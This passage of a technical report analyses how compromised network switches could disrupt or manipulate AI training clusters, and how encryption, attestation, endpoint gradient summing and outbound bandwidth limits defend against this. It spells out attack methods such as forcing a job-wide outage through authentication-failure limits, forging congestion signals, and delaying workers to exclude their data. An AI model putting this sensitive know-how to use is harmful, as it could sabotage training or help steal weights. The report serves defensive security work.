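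Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads from a GPU's power draw instead of its network traffic. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Using only these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the others, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which hides small updates among long stretches of inference, 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power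 when the weights change. They tested only one GPU. The method also requires physical access to the power cables, so it is of little use to someone who controls only the switches.

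## What a switch can still do to delivery

Encryption cannot make a switch forward packets, so an attacker who controls a switch can always interfere with delivery. Premise 6 is that this interference does not matter. The attacker can tell from the timing of the traffic when interference would do the most damage. The amount of damage depends on how quickly the network cards route around the interference and which signals from the switch they act on.

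### Dropped, delayed and misrouted packets

If a switch drops a packet, the sender gets no acknowledgement and resends it. In the protocol that Araujo and colleagues built, a network card that loses a packet on one path immediately stops using that path and bypasses the fault within a few tens of microseconds. If the switch delays a packet long enough, the sending card treats it as lost and reacts the same way. Reordering packets does little harm in this protocol because the cards can handle packets that arrive out of order, but RoCEv2 needs them in order. If the switch sends a packet to the wrong card, that card discards it, so the effect is the same as dropping it.

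A hostile second-tier switch can do little to any one connection because the connection has over a hundred other paths. A first-tier switch is more dangerous because it carries everything a card sends or receives in one plane. To keep the planes evenly loaded, the card replaces a failed path with another in the same plane, which goes through the same first-tier switch. If the card's link to that switch fails completely, the card detects the failure and moves its traffic to the other planes. Araujo and colleagues report that if the link only loses some packets, the card can't reliably determine whether the fault is at its own end or the receiver's, so it keeps using the plane.

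Their monitoring program, Clustermapper, covers this case. An agent on each server sends test packets to its first-tier switches and back, and together the agents test every link every millisecond. An operator can then tell the cards to avoid the bad plane. This works well against faults, but an attacker could drop only training data and forward the test packets, which return to their sender and are easy to recognise. The cards' counts of lost data packets would still reveal the problem, so an operator who suspects an attack should compare those counts with the test results.

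### Signals that cards obey

Switches also influence how fast cards send. Explicit congestion notification (ECN) uses two bits in the IP header, which a switch sets when its queue grows long. The receiver reports the mark to the sender, which slows down or chooses another path. Each switch uses the other six bits of that byte, the differentiated services code point (DSCP), to choose a packet's queue.

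Switches may rewrite both fields in transit, so the sender's authentication tag doesn't cover them. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium warns that tampering with them could cause a denial of service that the cards can't detect. Switches could sign their marks with a key, which would help against an attacker who could change the marks but not reach the key. But this would bring the switches back into the trusted computing base, and an attacker who controlled a switch could sign false marks or drop the packets.

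The consortium's main congestion control algorithm limits the harm from false marks by also measuring delay. The sender has a window, a limit on how much data it may have in flight, and adjusts it as follows:

| ECN mark | Queueing delay | Sender's response |
|---|---|---|
| No | Below target | Widens the window, faster if the delay is far below target |
| No | At or above target | Widens the window slightly |
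| Yes | Below target | Leaves the window alone |
| Yes | At or above target | Narrows the window, by at most half at a time |

False congestion marks alone stop a sender from speeding up, but a switch must also delay packets to slow it down. On a network with a 12-microsecond round trip, the default delay target is 9 microseconds if the switches trim packets and 12 if they don't, so the necessary delay is short. An attacker can also erase genuine marks, which makes senders widen their windows while a queue is already long, until packets are lost.

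Protocols that react to marks alone are more fragile. *Order P4-66* (2021) tested a software model of a compromised programmable switch with ordinary TCP traffic. Falsely marking 3% of a flow's segments more than doubled the flow's completion time. The paper argues that sampled traffic records and several monitoring tools would probably miss such an attack, and that another tool could attribute it to the wrong switch.

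RoCE receivers report congestion in separate notification packets, and *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that anyone in the network could forge them to slow a sender. Ultra Ethernet receivers instead report congestion in acknowledgements, which the transport security layer authenticates when it is on. A hostile switch then can't forge the acknowledgements that an overloaded receiver may use to cut a sender to one packet per round trip. It can still add false congestion marks to packets passing through it.

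The remaining signals vary in how much they add to an attacker's power:

- **Priority.** Acknowledgements normally travel in a fast queue and data in a slow one. By changing the DSCP, a switch can push acknowledgements into the slow queue at every later switch, or crowd the fast queue with data.
- **Packet trimming.** A hostile switch can trim packets even when its buffers aren't full. The consortium's rule is that a trimmed packet must not change a connection more than an attacker could by marking or dropping packets.
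- **Pause frames.** With priority flow control (PFC), a device whose buffers are filling tells its neighbour to stop sending one class of traffic, until another message or a timer ends the pause.

Pause frames are the most dangerous of these. When a switch is paused, its buffers fill and it pauses its neighbours in turn, so unlike dropped packets, a pause can spread to traffic that never passes through the hostile switch. End-to-end encryption can't help because a pause frame is a message between neighbours, not part of a packet sent from card to card.

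RoCE clusters have traditionally relied on PFC because RoCE was designed for networks that don't lose packets. The consortium advises against PFC on networks that allow loss, and Araujo and colleagues turned it off. Hoefler and colleagues note that Ultra Ethernet requires switches to support only ECN and spreading traffic over equal paths, with trimming optional. An operator can therefore remove the pause and trimming signals and still run Ultra Ethernet.

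### Why a small fault slows the whole job

In synchronous training, a delay to one card delays all of them. If each of 50,000 cards independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious delay during a step, about 39% of steps would be late. An attacker could make every step late by delaying the same card each time.

Araujo and colleagues saw this in a production run on 50,000 GPUs. A faulty optical transceiver on a first-tier switch repeatedly cut its four links over about a minute. Those links went to four servers, three of which were among the roughly 12,500 in the job. Throughput for the entire job fell by about 25% during that minute, then recovered fully without a crash.

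The table compares this event with other measurements by Araujo and colleagues and with a simulation in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026).

| Event | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transceiver on a first-tier switch fails repeatedly | Production run, 50,000 GPUs | Throughput down about 25% for a minute |
| Second-tier switch stops forwarding | Production run, 75,000 GPUs | Brief dip, then almost full speed |
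| First-tier switch goes down | Bandwidth test, 800-gigabit cards | About 100 gigabits per second lost per card |
| Cards take 100 milliseconds to recover from a failed link | Simulation, 256,000 GPUs | 99th-percentile exchange takes 53% longer |
| Cards take 300 milliseconds to recover | Same simulation | 99th-percentile exchange takes 260% longer |

The second row is the best evidence for premise 6. The switch stayed up but stopped forwarding, which affected about a quarter of the connections and dropped some 580,000 packets. The cards found other paths, and the job didn't slow when the operators' automation rebooted the switch. But the simulation suggests that this result depends heavily on fast recovery, and the simulation comes from a company that sells networks designed to recover quickly.

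If an attacker caused the conditions in the first row for one minute every hour, the run would lose about 0.4% of its throughput, or about $830,000 on a $200 million run. That is more than the encryption costs but far from ruinous. Crashes would waste much more time. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days and still spent more than 90% of its time training, so each interruption lost less than 19 minutes on average. An attacker who crashed a similar job every hour could waste up to about 30% of its time.

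Whether one switch can cause a crash depends largely on how the network is built. A card connected to a single switch is cut off if that switch fails, while a card connected to several network planes keeps running on the others. Detection speed also matters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that regular inspection found a failed switch in about 60 seconds, while the training software's default timeout was about ten minutes.

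Frequent accidental failures can also hide deliberate ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites another run, on 9,600 GPUs, whose monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months, or more than 400 a day. A few extra failures a day would be hard to notice unless they kept involving the same switch.

### Silencing a secure domain

Ultra Ethernet's security rules give a hostile switch another way to stop a job. Every card counts the packets that fail authentication in each domain. Once the count passes a configured limit, the card must "drop ALL packets on the domain", including genuine ones, and notify the key manager. The card resets the counter only after the operator has replaced the domain's key.

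An attacker can reach the limit by damaging genuine packets, or by copying one, flipping one bit and sending many copies. The domain number is readable, and in a two-tier network any switch can send packets to every card in its plane. A single switch could therefore silence every card in the job, though silencing one would be enough to stop synchronous training. The attacker could start again after the key change, so the operator would also have to find and isolate the switch.

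Any machine that can send packets to the cards could try the same thing, including another customer's hijacked server. Filters on the switches could block forged packets from servers, but that protection would require trusting the switches.

#### Why the limit exists

When encrypted data must arrive in order, a protocol can close the connection at the first bad tag, which gives an attacker one guess. Ultra Ethernet packets arrive in any order, so a card discards a bad packet and carries on, and the attacker can keep guessing under the same key. For v attempts on packets of L blocks, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most about

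v × (L + 1) / 2¹²⁸

One success would be serious, because it would also narrow down the secret value H and make later forgeries much easier.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium doesn't prescribe a limit, and its list of changes for version 1.0.3 doesn't include one. The table shows what different limits would mean for one card receiving a flood through one 100-gigabit port. The chances in the table are for 4,096-byte packets and are lower for shorter ones.

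| Limit on failures | Chance of a successful forgery | Time to reach it, 4,096-byte packets | Time to reach it, 100-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 0.3 milliseconds | 8 microseconds |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.3 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 2³⁶ (69 billion) | 2⁻⁸⁴ | 6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 2⁵² | 2⁻⁶⁸ | 47 years | 1.1 years |

A low limit adds almost no security, since the attacker's chance is negligible even in the last row. But it makes the denial of service easy and can turn an ordinary mistake into an outage. If the key manager gave one card the wrong key, every packet that card sent would count as a failure at its receivers. A switch with faulty memory could have the same effect by damaging packets and then computing valid Ethernet checksums for them.

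If keys change daily, an attacker could not reach a limit of 2⁴⁷ even by flooding all eight of a card's ports with short packets all day. The chance of a forgery on any of 8,000 cards would still be only about 2⁻⁶⁰. An operator should check that the card accepts a limit this high.

A high limit delays the built-in alarm, which goes off only when the limit is passed. The consortium defines both a warning level and a hard stop for packets sent under one key, but only a hard stop for authentication failures. The operator can read the failure counters and raise an alarm after a few hundred failures, so that the key manager can investigate while the job continues.

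In its list of threats, the consortium mentions closing the connection in response to excess failures, but its cipher rules require dropping everything in the domain. Closing one connection would do less damage, so it is worth testing how a particular card responds.

### Can delay change the trained model?

In ordinary synchronous training, delayed packets should only slow training down. Every machine waits until it has all the data, and a ring all-reduce adds the pieces in a fixed order, so late packets don't change the sums. Software that adds numbers in order of arrival could round slightly differently, but an attacker could hardly steer the model that way.

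This changes if the software continues without late workers. Suppose it sums gradients from only the first 62 of 64 workers to finish. An attacker who delays two particular workers can exclude their data, about 3% of every batch. If the software distributes the training data at random, the model learns from slightly less data, but if one worker reads only medical text, the attacker could keep that text out of the model. Authentication would not detect the attack, because every packet that arrived would still be genuine.

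*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) gives some idea of the effect of random losses. The experiment trained Llama 2 7B for 5,000 steps on 64 accelerators and let training continue while part of the exchanged data went missing:

| Share of data dropped | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 2.366 |
| 10% | 1.653 | 2.378 |
| 20% | 1.672 | 2.392 |
| 30% | 1.684 | 2.403 |
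| 40% | 1.710 | 2.430 |

Validation loss, which measures errors on text the model didn't train on, rose by only 2.7% even when 40% of the data was missing. This is reassuring about accidental data loss, but the experiment was a short run on a small model. It also didn't test a switch that always drops the same worker's data, which could have a different effect.

To use this attack deliberately, someone would have to know which worker holds which data. Encryption hides that, so the attacker would probably have to learn it from inside the company. An operator can prevent the attack by waiting for every worker, or by shuffling data among workers and recording whose gradients the software leaves out. The record then shows if one worker is late far more often than the rest. It also helps when operators remove slow servers from a job, since a hostile switch could make healthy servers look slow.

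### What attestation would add

Attestation shows that a switch started with approved software and settings, and the cards' records of loss and delay show how it treats traffic. Each detects some problems that the other misses.

| Problem | Would attestation detect it? | Would the cards' records detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised firmware | Yes, after the next start | Only if it disrupts traffic |
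| Attacker in the memory of approved software | Usually not | Only if the attacker disrupts traffic |
| Bug in approved software | No | Yes, if it disrupts traffic |
| Settings changed before start-up | Yes, if they differ from the approved ones | If they disrupt traffic |
| Approved settings that are wrong | No | If they disrupt traffic |
| Bad cable or transceiver | No | Yes |
| Someone unplugs the switch | No, it simply stops answering | Yes |

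For availability, the right-hand column covers far more, because anything that harms delivery has to show up in the cards' records of it. The cards need those records anyway to deal with accidents. The case for accepting premise 6 is therefore that a good training network already survives bad switches, whatever made them bad, and that an attacker who disrupts delivery causes some delay but exposes a valuable foothold. Operators can also remove a suspect switch with little disruption. Araujo and colleagues reboot second-tier switches without coordinating with the training jobs, though they take more care with first-tier ones, whose loss measurably affects the attached cards.

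Rebooting a switch also makes attestation more useful, because it clears an attacker who exists only in memory and produces a fresh report. The 1,000-server network described earlier has 128 second-tier switches. At two minutes each, an operator could restart and check them one at a time in a little over four hours.

The case against premise 6 is that an attacker could compromise many switches at once. Spare paths help only while some switches remain uncompromised. If the clusters run only three switch operating systems, a single malicious update could reach switches in every plane, and the attacker could stop them all during the last week of a run. The cards would detect this immediately but would have nowhere else to send their packets. Attestation could catch the unapproved update before the attacker used it, unless the manufacturer had also been compromised and the malicious version was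 on the approved list.

Attestation would also speed up recovery. An operator with 384 stopped switches has to decide which ones are safe to turn on again, and a signed report on each one's firmware would provide much of the answer within minutes. Without these reports, the operator would have to reinstall the software on every switch and trust that the attacker hadn't altered the firmware that loads it. A company that could tolerate losing a few days of training might accept that risk, but one racing to finish a run probably should not.

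## Jobs that need a trusted switch

The switches described so far only forward packets. Some designs give them other work, such as adding gradients or enforcing rules about who may send what. Premise 7 is that no switch does a job that needs trust. An operator can keep this premise true for gradients by having the endpoints add them, which is slower. Moving rule enforcement to the endpoints is harder, because some rules exist to restrain the endpoints.

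### Adding gradients inside the network

In a ring all-reduce, each machine sends almost twice the size of its gradients. If the switches can add, each machine sends its gradients once and receives the sum once. NVIDIA's SHARP does this in switches for InfiniBand, a networking technology that competes with Ethernet. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how the switch chips intercept the packets of a reduction, add the numbers in their arithmetic units as fast as the packets arrive, and send the result back to the machines.

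Ethernet is catching up. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, propose a protocol for clusters that use RoCE:

1. A central controller arranges the switches in a tree, with the machines as its leaves, and installs the forwarding rules.
2. Each machine sends a short message announcing the type and size of the exchange, followed by its gradients in ordinary RoCE packets.
3. Each switch adds the packets from the machines or switches below it and passes one packet of sums upward.
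4. The switch at the top completes the sum, and copies of it travel back down the tree.

Suppose 64 cards each hold 1 gigabyte of gradients. Each of eight first-tier switches connects eight cards, and one second-tier switch connects the first-tier switches. If the ring keeps neighbouring cards on the same switch wherever possible, only eight of its 64 hops cross the second tier. The table shows the total traffic across all the cables.

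| Cables | Ring all-reduce | Switches that add |
|---|---|---|
| Cards to first-tier switches | 126 GB | 64 GB |
| First tier to second tier | 15.75 GB | 8 GB |
| Second tier to first tier | 15.75 GB | 8 GB |
| First-tier switches to cards | 126 GB | 64 GB |
| Total | 283.5 GB | 144 GB |

This agrees with NVIDIA's statement that SHARP halves the data transferred. At 800 gigabits per second, the transfers take about 10 milliseconds instead of 20.

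If accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for all-reduces, switches that halved the wait would shorten the step by 10% and save up to $20 million on a $200 million run, far more than the encryption overhead. Losing these switches could therefore be by far the largest cost of encryption for an operator who would otherwise use them.

The real saving is probably smaller for most frontier models. Yuan and colleagues leave out the uneven data exchanges in mixture-of-experts models, which need a different design. On a small testbed with programmable switches, they sped up collectives by up to 1.59 times and training by up to 1.38 times.

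### Why a switch can't add AES-GCM ciphertext

AES-GCM hides a number by flipping some of its bits, so adding two ciphertexts doesn't generally give an encryption of the sum. Suppose two cards hold the numbers 3 and 5 in four bits, and the cipher's random-looking values for them are 9 and 12. The ciphertexts are 3 ⊕ 9 = 10 and 5 ⊕ 12 = 9. A switch that adds them gets 19, which wraps round to 3 in four bits. A receiver who knows both random-looking values and uses them to undo the flips gets 3 ⊕ 9 ⊕ 12 = 6, but the correct sum is 8.

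The authentication tag is a second obstacle. The new packet contains data that no sender encrypted, so no valid tag exists for it and the receiver discards it. Premise 2 requires this behaviour. Replacing packets with their sum alters traffic, and the tag check fails for any alteration, whether helpful or hostile.

Multicast requires less trust in the switch. The sender transmits its data once, and the switch delivers copies to several receivers. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks multicast over NVLink switches. Asad and Grunseid give the example of a routine that combines an all-reduce with the calculation after it, which has to use a version without multicast in this mode.

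But a switch can copy data without reading it, as long as the receivers share a key that decrypts the same ciphertext. In Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode, every member of a domain can already compute the sender's key. The delivery sublayer would still need changes, because it tracks packets on connections between two cards. Multicast is therefore compatible with premise 7 in principle, but having a switch sum AES-GCM ciphertexts is not.

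### Leaving the addition to the endpoints

The simplest choice is to keep end-to-end encryption and run the all-reduce without help from the Ethernet switches. Some jobs can recover the lost traffic saving another way. If the eight GPUs in a server all hold copies of the same weights, they can first add their gradients over NVLink, and each then exchanges only an eighth of the buffer with other servers. This cuts Ethernet traffic eightfold, far more than the switches could. It rarely works for large models, because operators usually split the weights across the GPUs in a server, so the GPUs have no matching gradients to add.

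### Trusting the switches that add

An operator can also give the switches encryption keys, an idea that has become more acceptable over time. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) judged that decrypting and re-encrypting at the switch would probably take too many resources. It suggested that operators might leave training traffic unencrypted because the switches sped up training so much.

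In UALink, an open alternative to NVLink for connecting accelerators in nearby racks, a switch now joins the trusted computing base when it takes part in collectives, according to *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up* (Shukla, 2026). The specification defines how to authenticate the switch and how to derive and replace its keys. The switch decrypts, processes and re-encrypts collective traffic, while traffic that it only forwards stays encrypted. Shukla works for Synopsys, which sells chip designs for UALink, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much trust the switches need.

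The Ultra Ethernet Consortium has not yet had to make this choice. Before version 1.0, its *Ultra Ethernet Specification Update* said the first release would include in-network collectives. After that release, the Consortium described them as work in progress in *Accelerating AI with Open Standards* and hoped to finish many of its new technologies in the first half of the following year. Version 1.0.2, from January 2026, introduced no new technical requirements. The standard classes switches as untrusted, so its designers will have to make an exception for switches that add numbers or find a way for switches to add encrypted numbers.

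Trusting the summing switches would bring most of the network into the trusted computing base. In the 1,000-server network described earlier, all 32 first-tier switches in each plane would have to sum data, and at least one second-tier switch would have to combine their results. That makes 33 of the 48 switches in each plane, or 264 of 384 overall. The operator would also have to trust the controller that installs the rules, since it controls whose data each switch receives.

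Attestation is more useful for switches that sum gradients than for switches that only forward traffic. A summing switch should get its keys only after it presents an acceptable attestation report, as a network card should. The weaknesses of attestation also matter more here, because an attacker who takes over approved software in memory can read plaintext gradients and change the sums. The operator can limit the damage by giving summing switches a key for a separate domain that carries only gradients. If these switches had the job's main Ultra Ethernet key, they could also read its checkpoints.

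### Encryption that permits addition

A third choice is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. General schemes are far too slow for this purpose and greatly enlarge the data. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) describes a much simpler scheme for all-reduce, which hides each number with addition instead of bit flips.

Suppose n machines hold the integers x₀ to xₙ₋₁. Each machine i has a secret mask mᵢ, which AES generates afresh for every number and every all-reduce. All arithmetic wraps round at 2ᵇ, where b is the number of bits. Machine i sends

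cᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁

and the last machine leaves out the subtraction. When the switches add all the ciphertexts, every mask except the first cancels:

c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁ = (x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁) + m₀

Suppose three machines hold the eight-bit values 5, 7 and 9, with the masks 200, 30 and 100. Each machine adds its own mask, and the first two also subtract the next machine's mask, so with wrapping at 256 they send 175, 193 and 109. The switch adds these to get 477, which wraps round to 221. Every machine can compute the first mask, and subtracting 200 leaves 21, the correct sum. The switch does only ordinary addition on numbers that look random to it, and the ciphertext is no longer than the data.

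#### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran their software on a supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network, using up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines. It reached about 80% of the speed of the machine's standard communication library. In simulated training, steps took 31% longer for ResNet-152, an image model whose communication consists only of all-reduces, and 3% to 17.5% longer for three other models, including GPT-3. These figures measure the slowdown from masking but not the time a summing switch would save.

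The software would have trouble keeping up with today's network speeds. Its fastest version encrypted about 9 gigabytes per second on one processor core and decrypted about 18. An 800-gigabit card sending and receiving at full speed would need about 17 such cores, and a server with eight cards about 133. Newer cores are faster, but the gradients would still have to leave the GPU and pass through the processor. A practical version would have to run on the accelerator or in the network card's hardware. Chrapek and colleagues expect that such hardware could do much of the extra work while the computation runs.

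#### Gradients are not integers

Training software usually stores gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a separate exponent. It can convert them to integers, but the integers need room for the sum, which across 64 machines can be 64 times as large as any one value. If an operator converts 16-bit gradients into 32-bit integers, the traffic doubles and the saving disappears. Chrapek and colleagues rule out any scheme that more than doubles the data for the same reason. Packing the gradients into 16-bit integers keeps the saving but loses precision.

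Their alternative works on floating-point numbers directly. All machines multiply the number at a given position by the same secret random factor r, the switch adds the products, and the machines divide the result by r. The switch needs a modified arithmetic unit because the encrypted exponents are two bits longer and wrap around.

The protection is also weaker, as Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge. Because every machine uses the same r at a given position, a switch can divide one machine's ciphertext by another's to get very nearly the ratio of their gradients. This can reveal, for instance, that the two gradients would move a weight in opposite directions. It doesn't reveal the gradients, but a switch that had one machine's value could calculate all the others at that position.

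#### What it does for integrity

Neither version detects tampering. With masked integers, a switch can add 1,000 to any element of the sum, and the machines will decrypt a result that is 1,000 too high. The floating-point version is worse, because a switch can reverse the sign of every gradient by flipping one bit in each number, or leave out one machine's contribution, and the result still decrypts to plausible values. With masked integers, leaving out a machine would produce obvious nonsense, since the masks would no longer cancel.

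Chrapek and colleagues discuss adding a tag that switches can also sum. Each machine sends, with each ciphertext c,

σ = (s − c) / Z mod p

where p is a large prime number, Z is a secret that all the machines share, and s is a fresh secret number for that ciphertext. The switch adds the tags separately. The machines then check that the sum of the ciphertexts plus Z times the sum of the tags equals the sum of the secret numbers. A switch that doesn't know Z can't adjust the tags to fit an altered sum.

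Adding a 64-bit tag to every 32-bit number triples the traffic. Each machine would send three gigabytes to sum one gigabyte, 50% more than in a ring with ordinary encryption. Chrapek and colleagues also knew of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

The endpoints could check the result with less overhead. After the exchange, each machine multiplies its original integers by secret random coefficients modulo a large prime p and adds up the products. The machines share these totals over ordinary encrypted connections, add them together, and compare the result with the same calculation on the sum that the switch returned. An altered sum would pass only if the errors happened to cancel, which has a probability of about one in p. The check adds only a few bytes of traffic and one multiplication per number, but it requires exact arithmetic, so it works for integers but not for rounded floating-point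 sums. It would also detect tampering by a trusted switch that an attacker had taken over.

Additive encryption could therefore satisfy premise 7 with the switches left untrusted, but it isn't ready for a frontier training run. For now, an operator who wants both encryption and a modest trusted computing base should add gradients at the endpoints. Homomorphic methods also don't always remove the switch from the trusted computing base. In *NET-SA* (2025), the switch adds up the seeds of the masks while a central server adds up the masked gradients. This prevents the server from reading any one machine's data, but the switch has to hold the seeds.

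### Rules that restrain the endpoints

Network switches also keep customers apart, block forbidden traffic, record who communicates with whom, and limit how much data leaves the cluster. End-to-end encryption only partly replaces these functions.

| Rule | What encryption already provides | What still needs a trusted device |
|---|---|---|
| Keep customers apart | Customers with separate keys can't read or forge each other's data | Stopping floods of packets from another customer's server |
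| Block unencrypted traffic | Nothing, if a server has encryption turned off | Seeing what a badly configured server actually sends |
| Record connections | Nothing | A record that a hijacked server can't edit |
| Limit outbound data | Nothing | Counting bytes on every route out |

Switches usually separate customers with virtual networks. Each packet carries a network number, and the switch delivers it only to ports on that network. In its description of AI networks, Broadcom lists this separation and encryption as different layers. A hijacked switch can ignore the numbers, so separate keys for each customer protect content better. UALink 2.0 uses both, grouping each customer's accelerators into a "virtual pod" with its own keys.

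Blocking unencrypted traffic is useful because encryption is often optional. But a switch without the keys can only check that a packet has the header of an encrypted packet. It can't verify the authentication tag, so a hijacked server could send plaintext behind that header. The rule catches plaintext sent by mistake, but only a receiver with the key can tell whether a packet is really encrypted.

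An operator can avoid relying on any single switch's logs by comparing records from the sending and receiving ends. If a first-tier switch logs sending a million packets to a card that logged receiving two million, one of the two records is wrong. This doesn't help when an attacker controls both a server and its switch, or when the operator doesn't have the destination's records.

#### A hijacked server with valid keys

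Encryption between endpoints doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a server in the training job from stealing the model. The server has valid keys, and its GPUs hold weights in plaintext, so the attacker can encrypt the weights and send them to an outside address without failing any cryptographic check. The encryption also helps the attacker, because a device on the path can't tell stolen weights from legitimate traffic by looking inside the packets.

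The device can still count them. A frontier model is very large, so a limit on outbound traffic makes theft slow. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, give the size of Kimi K3, a recent open model, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a thief would have to send 2.8 terabytes:

| Outbound limit | Time to send the model |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second (one network card) | 28 seconds |
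| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days |

A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in four bits, at some cost in quality, so the limit needs a margin.

RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights listed physical limits on bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world among the measures needed against the most capable states. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, so that the weights, which are large, would take longer to steal.

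Limits on outgoing traffic suit training better than serving. A training cluster needs to send out little besides logs and results if its checkpoints are stored inside the protected area. A cluster that serves users also has to send them answers. If it generated a million tokens per second at about four bytes each, it would send 32 megabits per second, and a thief who doubled that traffic would have the whole model in about eight days. The operator would have to notice the extra traffic before then.

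The device that counts or blocks data has to be trusted to enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls it can let the data through. The hijacked server can't do the counting, since the limit exists to restrain it. Premise 7 is therefore false for whichever device enforces the limit.

### Putting the rules in a few devices

An outbound limit doesn't require the operator to trust every switch. The operator can enforce it at the edge of the network, in the network cards or in the few routers through which traffic leaves the cluster.

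#### Rules in the network cards

A network card with its own processor can block packets to any address outside the job, even if an attacker controls the server's operating system. This works only if the card takes its rules from the operator and not from its server. The operator already has to trust the cards because they hold the keys, so enforcing the rules there adds no new devices to the trusted computing base. It does add software to the cards, which means more bugs.

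The key manager also helps if it never issues a key for a destination outside the job, because an uncompromised card won't open a protected connection without one. But a hijacked card can send anything, including ciphertext under a key the attacker chose. The operator therefore needs a second device, outside the card, to enforce the outbound limit.

#### Rules at the border

A cluster with 384 switches might connect to the outside through only four border routers. A traffic limit at these routers covers every server, as long as every cable leaving the protected area goes through one of them. A hijacked internal switch can't get around the limit, because it can send packets only along the cables plugged into it.

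The limit therefore depends on cables that operators can easily overlook. Switches have management ports, which usually connect to a separate network for administrators. A hijacked server could send stolen weights to a hijacked switch, which could pass them out through its management port. Servers' baseboard controllers have their own network connections, and storage systems may copy data to another site. The limit works only if each of these routes passes through a border device that enforces it.

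If the backend and frontend are virtual networks on the same physical network, and the limit on outbound traffic depends on switch settings to keep them apart, every switch that enforces this separation is part of the trusted computing base, because changing one setting could open a route that bypasses the limit. Separate cables cost more, but they keep the two networks apart without relying on software.

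The operator can also reduce how much it has to trust the border devices. A port whose hardware runs at 10 megabits per second can't send faster, even if an attacker controls the router's software. Logs can leave over an optical link that has only a transmitter at the inside end and only a receiver at the outside end, so nothing can come back in, though this link needs a speed limit too. Where a faster link is necessary, the operator can put two routers from different manufacturers in series, each with its own limit, so that an attacker would have to take over both.

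Attestation takes little effort for so few devices, and it can confirm that each one started with the approved limit in its settings, but it would miss a limit that an attacker raised afterwards. The operator can test for this by regularly trying to send a large file of random data out of the cluster from an ordinary server, and checking that the transfer slows to the permitted rate and that someone responds to the alarm.
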